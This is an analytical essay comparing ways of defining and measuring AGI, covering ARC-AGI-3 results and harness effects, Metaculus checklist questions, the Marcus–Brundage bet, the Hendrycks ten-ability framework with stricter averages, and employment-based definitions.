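| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
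| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why the spring models did so badly. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but could not use that to form a plan. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had seen the container rotate and the paint go on, but it never worked out that it should combine the two actions to copy the pattern. Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, as when GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout. They could also win a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required it to match shapes and push them,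 and it never recovered.

Astra made few such mistakes. With the provider's harness, it must have completed every level of all 55 test games, because missing just the last level of one five-level game would have limited its score to about 99.4%. ARC Prize reports that Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median successful player, a lower standard than the best player.

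Astra was less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, roughly 27 times what the foundation paid a person to attempt one. Whether a system meets the definition of AGI as learning any skill "as efficiently as a human can" therefore depends on which resource is measured. The foundation chose to count actions because they can be compared directly between people and machines and reflect how much experience a player needed.

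### What the two harnesses measure

Under the standard harness, every model is told briefly, in the same words, that it is playing a game and should try to win. On the next turn, the model sees what it wrote in its reply but not its private reasoning, so it can leave itself notes in the reply. In the July version, according to OpenAI, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

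The provider's harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI calls these two settings retained reasoning and compaction, and uses both in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Turning them on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. Without them, the model had to interpret the game from scratch at every move. This may partly explain what the foundation saw in May, when GPT-5.5 kept proposing new theories of a game and never settled on one.

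The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. It had hired researchers to build some for three public games and then tested them on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that scores achieved with a harness partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who wrote it, and that a future AGI would not need task-specific help.

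But memory is hardly task-specific help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply in which Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings available to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results. It says the standard harness shows how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the provider's shows how well a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

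Memory mattered far more than extra reasoning for Astra. Its standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, but with the provider's harness it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including with reasoning turned off. Under the standard harness, it compensated with a compact shorthand it invented for its notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms.

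TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's role. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on harder games with the same kind of memory, so much of the improvement must have come from the model.

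The right harness for the adversarial definition depends on the conditions under which the humans were tested. The testers in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a machine that keeps its reasoning plays under conditions closer to theirs. But they had no computer to program. In another of the foundation's experiments, Astra could run code, and during a single game it wrote a maze solver, a combat planner and a patrol predictor. That result reflects the performance of the model and its tools together, so the human baseline is not a fair comparison.

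Other developers have found that better records help. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the foundation's 2026 prize for papers by letting a model use code to search a complete history of its games. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) had an open-source model keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, working offline on one graphics card. Because Frieder prepared the system for these tests, the result is weaker evidence of generality than Astra's, but it shows that developers can close a gap quickly once they know where it is.

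### Why the opening scores are so low

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the central design rule as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI". AI systems are bound to score low at first on a test built this way, whatever else they can do.

Suppose designers write 1,000 puzzles that people can solve. The best AI solves 950, and the designers publish only the 50 it failed. It scores 0% on the published test, as would a system that could solve none of the 1,000. A year later, a new model solves 990 of the original puzzles, including 40 of the published 50. The score on the published test has risen from 0% to 80%, but the share of all 1,000 puzzles that AI can solve has risen only from 95% to 99%.

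Some of the rise in scores can happen without any progress. If a model solves a certain puzzle half the time and the designers select that puzzle after one failure, the same model has an even chance of solving it on the next attempt. A model with different weaknesses may also do well on puzzles that the designers chose to defeat another model.

The foundation's selection is milder than this. The foundation says it screened the individual games of ARC-AGI-3 by how well people and random play did on them, and used early AI tests to guide the overall design. In a preview contest in summer 2025, before the design was finished, the best entry scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The general problem remains, because the designers were looking for a kind of task that would be hard for AI.

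Low opening scores are therefore good evidence of a gap but poor evidence of how long it will last. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the 3% among its reasons to doubt that AGI is very near. Another post there, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, stresses that the choice of tasks matters and describes the GPT models' results on ARC-AGI-2 as mostly a flat line. Under the adversarial definition, 3% was enough to show that o3 was not AGI, but it was a misleading guide to the future, since AI had largely mastered the test about a year after its release. Scores can also stay near zero while a model improves, because it may be getting better at every part of a puzzle and still get the whole answer wrong.

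In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* raised the possibility that the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were "a fleeting artifact" that would vanish once models had better memory or understood unfamiliar games better. By early September, models had improved in both ways.

### What Chollet expected

Under Chollet's criterion, AGI will have arrived when nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. The criterion doesn't predict when that will happen, but his published judgements before Astra suggest that he thought it was some way off. In January 2026, he and his co-authors wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". They also expected the AI of the time to take another five to ten years to spread through the economy. The April edition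 of *ARC-AGI-3*, for which Chollet was the benchmark designer, described such machines as "still well outside our reach".

None of these statements gives a year, so Astra could not show that they had the date wrong. It did disprove the foundation's more specific prediction that AI would need many more actions than a person even in games it could solve. In a September post that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize acknowledged that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. It also called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but did not call it AGI or say how far away the remaining abilities are.

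TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop planned yearly versions up to a fifth, each aimed at the largest remaining gap. On that schedule, the fifth would appear in 2028. The plan would make little sense unless Knoop thought a gap would probably still exist then, though planning a test for 2028 is weaker than predicting that AGI will not arrive before that year.

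### Does a fourth version move the goalposts?

According to ARC Prize, a perfect score would not prove AGI because the games, unlike much of life, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals. A system could win all 135 games and still be hopeless at deciding which of several research projects is worth a year's work. TNW quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

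Critics can fairly reply that the foundation encouraged people to expect more. It put "AGI" in the test's name, called the series "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence", and said the official leaderboard should help the public see how close models were to human-level general intelligence. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, argued that a system is effectively AGI if it beats the best-known test of progress towards AGI after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* also pointed out that the test was beaten within six months.

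The order of events shows that the foundation did not invent a fourth version in September as an excuse. The foundation warned about saturation at the launch, when no model scored even 1%, and Knoop's plan for later versions dates from the same time. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that work on ARC-AGI-4 was under way in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen Astra's results.

The complaint may apply more strongly to what the fourth version measures. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and wants to test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. In September the foundation was also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. Most people have never had a paradigm-shifting idea, and hardly anyone could produce one in a 90-minute test session. ARC-AGI-4 will continue the same search if it requires small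 inventions that ordinary testers can manage, such as a new tool for an unfamiliar game, but if it requires the originality of a great scientist, the foundation will have changed the reference human. The foundation's results from human testers should show which it has done.

AI systems are also beating each new version sooner. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted about one. The foundation ran its first public trial of ARC-AGI-3 games eight months before launch, and Astra nearly reached a perfect score just over five months after launch. If designers need longer to build each test than AI needs to beat it, there will be months when no current version shows a large gap. Nobody will know then whether tasks that show one have become impossible to create or the designers haven't finished the next set.

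## Fixed checklists: Metaculus questions and public bets

Someone eventually has to settle a forecasting question, so forecasters have often defined AGI with a checklist rather than a test that its designers keep revising. The question's author writes the list once, people forecast when a single system will meet every item, and whoever settles the question later checks each one. ARC Prize has changed its test twice since 2019 and is preparing to change it again, but Metaculus can still score a forecast from 2020 against much the same list that the forecaster read.

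### "Weakly general AI"

Metaculus has two well-known questions of this kind. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system to do four things:

1. Consistently pass the kind of Turing test that decides the Loebner Silver Prize, the text-only award in a contest for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection, or on a comparable set where people score above 90%.
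3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. The system sees only images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that refers to something different when one word is changed. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" is the piano, but if "wide" becomes "narrow", "it" is the door. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about pianos and doors to tell which one "it" refers to.

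The criteria describe all four items as easy for a typical college-educated person. That is an odd description of the SAT item, since about three-quarters of test takers score below the required level.

The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can discuss its own answers and its progress in the game. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*, argues that this excludes very little. Someone could further train a model such as GPT-5 on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. The same network would then do all three and could talk about them, but the extra training would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. However, Metaculus also asks for "a single system applicable to many problems", and an administrator could reasonably reject a model built for this list.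 The wording leaves that decision to the administrator's judgement, which a checklist is supposed to make unnecessary.

### "General AI"

The harder question opened in August 2020. Under the criteria that Metaculus was using in February 2026, one system must be able to:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio files.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions when given a suitable robot body.
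3. Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice question set by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that covers 57 subjects.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first program for each one.

The human standard also differs. These items only have to be "completable by at least some humans", and the same person doesn't have to complete them all. For example, a lawyer who builds model cars would still fail most of the programming problems.

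An earlier version of the MMLU item also required at least 75% in every subject. By February 2026 Metaculus had dropped that minimum and kept only the average, leaving the number of items on the list unchanged. A system could now score 30% in one subject, barely better than guessing among four answers, and still average 90% if it scored just over 91% in each of the other 56.

A single successful demonstration is also enough to satisfy the criterion for the Turing test or the model car, even though the system has to pass the conversation test "reliably". Suppose a system has a 20% chance of passing a well-run test. If five groups each organise one, the chance that at least one of them reports a pass is 67%. An adversarial definition would instead disqualify a system after one genuine failure.

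### Which items have AI systems met?

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, counted three of the four "weakly general" items as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

His tally uses three different models, but the question requires one. This is the least serious problem with the tally, because a newer model could probably do what all three did.

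It is more doubtful that GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test item. Metaculus' administrators noted that judges in past Loebner contests had asked Winograd questions, so they interpreted the item as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the item on the basis of an easier test. The model's best-known pass came in five-minute chats with students and paid volunteers, who mostly made small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test item is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one.

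The SAT score is beyond dispute, but people can dispute whether a model meets the limit of ten exams in its training data. Developers train large models on huge amounts of internet text, where SAT papers are easy to find, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data. On a strict reading, a model trained on too many SAT papers would not qualify even with a perfect score.

The Turing test alone keeps the harder question from resolving, since no published experiment appears to have combined two hours of conversation with capable, determined judges. The MMLU and APPS items are written exams that any developer can run, but Metaculus resolves the question as a whole, so a high score on either has no official effect until a system also meets the other requirements.

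The model car task depends on robotics, where language models are only starting to show what they can do. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several models control of a robotic arm, a real four-legged robot and simulated bodies, including a humanoid, to test whether they could perceive a scene and issue commands that reliably changed it. Assembling a model car requires the same abilities, but with small parts and over many steps, where an early mistake can spoil later ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, that no deployed humanoid robot comes anywhere near 1% of a human's productivity. That is a poor sign for robots in general use, but Metaculus would accept one successful assembly by any suitable robot, however slow.

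### How the items decay

A checklist stays fixed even when the things it refers to change. The Loebner Prize has lapsed, and Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". The "weakly general" question is less affected because it asks for a test *of the type* that would win the prize, but an administrator now has to imagine how the judges of a defunct contest would have voted.

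Two forecasts show how much it matters whether a question depends on a particular institution. In a copy from December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had a community forecast of 60% from 791 people. Five people forecast when the medal itself would be awarded, and their median date was July 2031. That sample is tiny, but it makes sense to expect the medal to be awarded some time after a system is able to win it.

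The Winograd item became a weaker test for a different reason. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* explains that the challenge was meant to defeat systems that relied on statistics from large collections of text instead of understanding the sentences. Statistical methods did far better than its designers had expected. The question's author tried to guard against this by requiring a "robust" version, but a score of 90% is now weaker evidence of understanding than it seemed when the designers wrote the first schemas.

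The Ferrari model kit in the Metaculus question has also become dated. The link to the manufacturer's assembly guides now goes to an archived copy, and if the kit becomes hard to buy, resolving the question will depend more on the words "or the equivalent."

Other items may remain open because developers have little reason to attempt them. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the "weakly general" question has been settled in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing program Agent57 appeared, and that it stayed open because it requires one unified system to learn Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours. Customers are not asking for a chatbot that can do this. To resolve the question, a developer would have to limit the practice, record the run and rule out earlier training on the game.

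That does not mean today's models would succeed. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people, or fewer, but those games pause until the player acts, while Montezuma's Revenge requires the player to time jumps over moving enemies. An item may therefore remain open because models lack the ability, because people lack interest in trying it, or both, and the date on which somebody meets it will not show which.

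One remedy is to count what AI *could* do, but this makes an item harder to settle. In *hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster checks a prediction that AI could make a passable visual novel, a story game in which the player chooses what happens next, from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models judged that this had probably already happened and pointed to games whose sellers advertise them as almost entirely AI-made. The forecaster suspected that most of those games had needed more human work than one prompt, so none clearly met the criteria, but thought that a good harness could probably produce one that did.

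### The arithmetic of meeting every item

Requiring every item makes a checklist much harder to complete than any of its items. Suppose a forecaster thinks that each of four items has a 50% chance of being met by 2028, and that the items are independent, so that news about one says nothing about the others. The chance that all four are met by then is

$$0.5^4 = 0.0625$$

or about 6%. For the whole list to have a 50% chance, each item needs a probability of

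$$0.5^{1/4} \approx 0.84$$

A forecaster can therefore expect every item to fall by 2028 and still give a much later median date for the list. The effect depends on the number of items and on how many of them a system has to meet:

| Rule | Chance of success if each item is 50% likely | Probability each item needs for an overall 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 | 25% | 71% |
| All of 4 | 6% | 84% |
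| All of 10 | 0.1% | 93% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 5% | 74% |
| At least 2 of 4 | 69% | 39% |

Real items are not independent, because better models tend to improve at many things together. Suppose that progress by 2028 is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each item has an 80% chance in the fast case and a 20% chance in the slow one. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

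$$\frac{0.8^4 + 0.2^4}{2} \approx 0.21$$

or 21%. If the items always fell together, it would be 50%. Correlation can't raise it further than that, since a list is never more likely to be complete than its least likely item is to be met.

The least likely item often matters more than all the others. If three items each have a 95% chance and assembling the model car has a 20% chance, the whole list has a 17% chance if the items are independent, and at most 20% however strongly they are correlated. A forecaster who gives these probabilities is mostly forecasting robotics, so news that a model has done very well on the programming problems should hardly change the forecast.

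A list can also have the opposite bias if only a few items are enough. The prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* concerns an offer by Matthew Barnett, whose Turing test rules appeared earlier, and a co-author named Tamay. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of several milestones would occur by the start of 2026, so their opponents needed only two. One milestone was a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, which is stricter about weak subjects than the average score Metaculus now uses. Another was a training run of more than 10³⁰ operations or on hardware that would cost $1 billion, so a company could help settle the bet just by spending enough. At one point the market gave Barnett and Tamay an 8% chance of winning.

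### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published a list that does not require every item. The question in Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, is whether AI will be able to do at least eight of these ten tasks by that date:

1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters' motives and conflicts.
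2. Read new mainstream novels and reliably answer similar questions, including about things that the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases.
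6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert. Gluing existing libraries together does not count.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
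10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Marcus and Brundage classify the first four as tasks for ordinary adults, the next two as tasks for experts, and the last four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware. A later clarification of the mathematics task requires the AI to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, but only papers that rely on results already in formal libraries or within a limited amount of further reading. This is still demanding, because a system that converts 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of converting all 20.

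If AI can do eight of the ten tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Someone taking Brundage's side of an ordinary bet at those odds would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. If the tasks were independent and equally likely, each would need about an 89% chance. However, both men promised to donate their own stake whatever happens, so the winner decides where the whole $22,000 goes. The odds are therefore more a public statement of Brundage's confidence than a financial risk, and the two men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

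A panel acceptable to both men will decide the outcome, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. The tasks must not need ten completely separate systems, but some tailoring is allowed, since people also watch films before they write good screenplays. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort as a guide. The panel should not mark a task as failed just because nobody had a commercial reason to try it. This clause addresses the problem of Montezuma's Revenge, but the judges may have to assess work that AI never produced, such as whether a screenplay would have deserved an Oscar.

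The rule of eight allows two failures, but three of the tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. An AI that does the other seven perfectly still loses unless it manages at least one of those three. If it has an independent 20% chance at each, it has a 49% chance of winning the bet. At 10% each, it has a 27% chance.

Forrester complained in September 2026 that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The criticism is fair if someone uses the list as a minimum standard for AGI, since hardly any human could meet it. But Marcus and Brundage said only that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality. Seven successes would fall short of the bet's threshold, but would not show that an AI lacked generality.

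In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. Related forecasts for single tasks, with a deadline of 2030, were 99% for the task about novels and 90% for the one about proofs. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. This was easier for him to get right than the bet, which allows more than one system.

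In September 2026 Marcus put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero", and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he repeated that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. But he is one of the two bettors, and the panel has to apply a more generous test by deciding what AI could have done by the deadline with a million dollars and ten weeks of work.

### Easier to settle, easier to train for

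Outsiders can see what remains to be done much more clearly with a checklist than with an adversarial search. A forecaster can follow four items, put a probability on each and see when a model meets one. Someone forecasting the result of an adversarial search has to guess which tasks people will think of, how good the searchers will be and how long they will keep looking. Adding a harder task to a checklist after seeing what a new model can do would also require changing the published criteria.

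Developers can also read the checklist and train a system to meet it. The four "weakly general" items have been public since January 2020, and the model described on the Effective Altruism Forum could meet three of them after training on little else. An adversarial searcher would quickly find tasks it fails, such as writing a seating plan or a bedtime story. A checklist can also be too strict, because a system that does nearly everything people do might never meet it if no one has the system play Montezuma's Revenge.

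Both Metaculus lists include a Turing test, which is a limited form of adversarial search. A developer training a system specifically to satisfy either list would find this test harder to prepare for than MMLU or the SAT.

The Marcus–Brundage tasks instead fix the kind of task but leave open the choice of film, novel or game, which must be new. A developer can train a model to discuss films in general, but not to discuss one that has yet to be released. How demanding the test is therefore depends on how the panel chooses. The terms of the bet allow it to pick ten films at random from a year's releases, which would show how the system does on typical films, or to look for the film most likely to confuse the system, which would be a small adversarial search.

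## Definitions by average score and by economic output

A system can fail some tasks and still qualify as AGI under a definition based on average score or an economic threshold, whereas a single failure can disqualify it under a checklist or an adversarial search.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

The most developed average-score definition comes from *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published in October 2025. They wanted to make precise the idea of an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its abilities. They used the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give in person are now based on the theory.

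The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth ten points:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle that falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra, probability and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
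| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a novel draft from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
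| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability has parts with their own points. In auditory processing, for example, recognising speech is worth four points and keeping a rhythm is worth one. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, reasoning contributed seven, and mathematics and auditory processing contributed six each.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the framework harder to train for than a published exam, though two graders may give the same system different scores.

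The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, warns that tests made for people can mislead when given to machines. Their designers meant them to distinguish between people and assumed that every test taker had the basic features of human intelligence. In people, abilities tend to rise and fall together, so a few good results make it likely that the rest are adequate. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. When scores are that uneven, high marks on the abilities in the table give much less assurance about untested abilities.

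Marcus makes a related objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that doing well on tasks is not enough evidence of general intelligence. On this view, AGI originally meant competence that holds up in unfamiliar situations rather than success on a fixed set of tasks. Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors. The two positions are compatible if graders keep finding new tests, but the score then depends on how hard they look, as in an adversarial search.

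### What a zero in memory costs

GPT-5 lost ten points because it could not store new long-term memories, as many as it would have lost if it were totally deaf. A system that did everything else perfectly would score 90%. If a law firm employed that system as an assistant, each morning it would have forgotten the clients, the state of every case and all the corrections from the day before.

Developers can partly make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting a record of earlier work into its context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because strong working memory hides the missing long-term memory. They argue that the method is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A grader still has to decide whether looking up notes on earlier work counts as remembering it. People use notes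 too, but they also get better at the job as they do it.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example of a 90% system with "amnesia" to warn that the total could mislead, and they recommend reporting all ten results along with it. That is good advice for anyone studying a system, but a forecasting question or a contract needs a yes or a no, which requires a rule for turning the ten results into a single answer.

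Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI. No ability can earn more than ten points, so a system needs full marks in every ability, and strength in mathematics cannot make up for a lack of memory. They say that full marks represent mastery of everything they test. Many graduates have forgotten their calculus, so a typical graduate would probably fall short too.

The trade-offs return with any passing score below 100%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) ask when a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95%. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the framework, gives this a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a repost of the essay, he added that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. To score above 95%, a system needs more than half the points for memory storage, even if it is perfect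 elsewhere. But it could lose all four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and still pass with 96%, though few hospitals would want such a system.

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the remaining gaps. They think only memory storage needs a breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. If so, the date depends mostly on one ability out of ten. A straight line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 would reach 95% in the second half of 2028. This is close to Khoja's median but adds little support for it, because memory storage contributed nothing to the rise.

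Nobody appears to have published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so 57% is out of date for current AI. Memory may still be a weak point. Forrester notes that GPT-6 Astra taught itself unfamiliar games during the ARC-AGI-3 test, but that "the learning dies with the run". If Astra also fails to retain what it learns in other work, it would lose most of the ten points for memory storage.

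### Stricter averages

An average can also penalise weak abilities more heavily. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary mean with a family of means:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here *n* is the number of abilities, *s* is the score on each one, and *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores' product. Lower values penalise weakness still more, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score, which an adversarial definition uses. Fourati considers the lowest score alone an impractical measure of progress because it changes only when the worst ability improves. Fourati therefore averages the results for all values of *p* from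 −1 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| *p* = −1 | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's ordinary mean here is one point above the 57% that Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The 24% is less reliable than it looks because it depends on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero score with one millionth of full marks. Using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to nearly 40% without any change in its memory.

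Fourati also finds it encouraging that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% to 18%. This is weak support because the designers of ARC-AGI-2 looked for puzzles that were hard for AI.

The stricter means are more useful for showing which improvements matter. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from zero to three out of ten, its ordinary mean would rise by three percentage points, while its true geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

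### Paid work as the standard

Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test to replace the Turing test. To pass, programs must be able to automate important jobs. Examples in his lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A program without a body would fail part of the test because it could not do physical work such as cleaning.

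According to MIRI, Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs, then decided that it was enough for people to be able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. The change can bring the date forward by years, because laws, unions and customers' habits may keep people in jobs that a machine could do. It also makes the date harder to observe, because it is harder to count the accountants a machine could replace than those who have lost their jobs.

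MIRI favoured Nilsson's test and suggested making it more exact by listing important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial licence. It admitted that this was a little unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams. The list would also turn an economic definition into a checklist, and a system that passes a driving test may not be able to deliver freight reliably for a year.

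OpenAI's charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that needs an expert beside it, and "outperform" requires more than a tie. "Most" permits gaps, while "economically valuable" determines which gaps count. The charter gives no unit for measuring any of this. Suppose an economy has 100 workers:

| Occupation | Workers | Annual wage | Total wages |
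|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 40 | $25,000 | $1.0 million |
| Drivers | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million |
| Accountants | 20 | $90,000 | $1.8 million |
| Lawyers | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million |

The accountants and lawyers make up half of the occupations and 30% of the workers, and they earn 63% of the wages. A system that outperforms only them is AGI if "most" refers to wages, but not if it refers to occupations or workers.

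If the system draws up accounts and contracts for almost nothing, employers will pay people much less for that work. Most of the remaining wages will go to care workers and drivers, whose work the system cannot do as well. Unless the definition uses wages from a fixed year, the system could stop qualifying as AGI because it has lowered the wages for the work it does.

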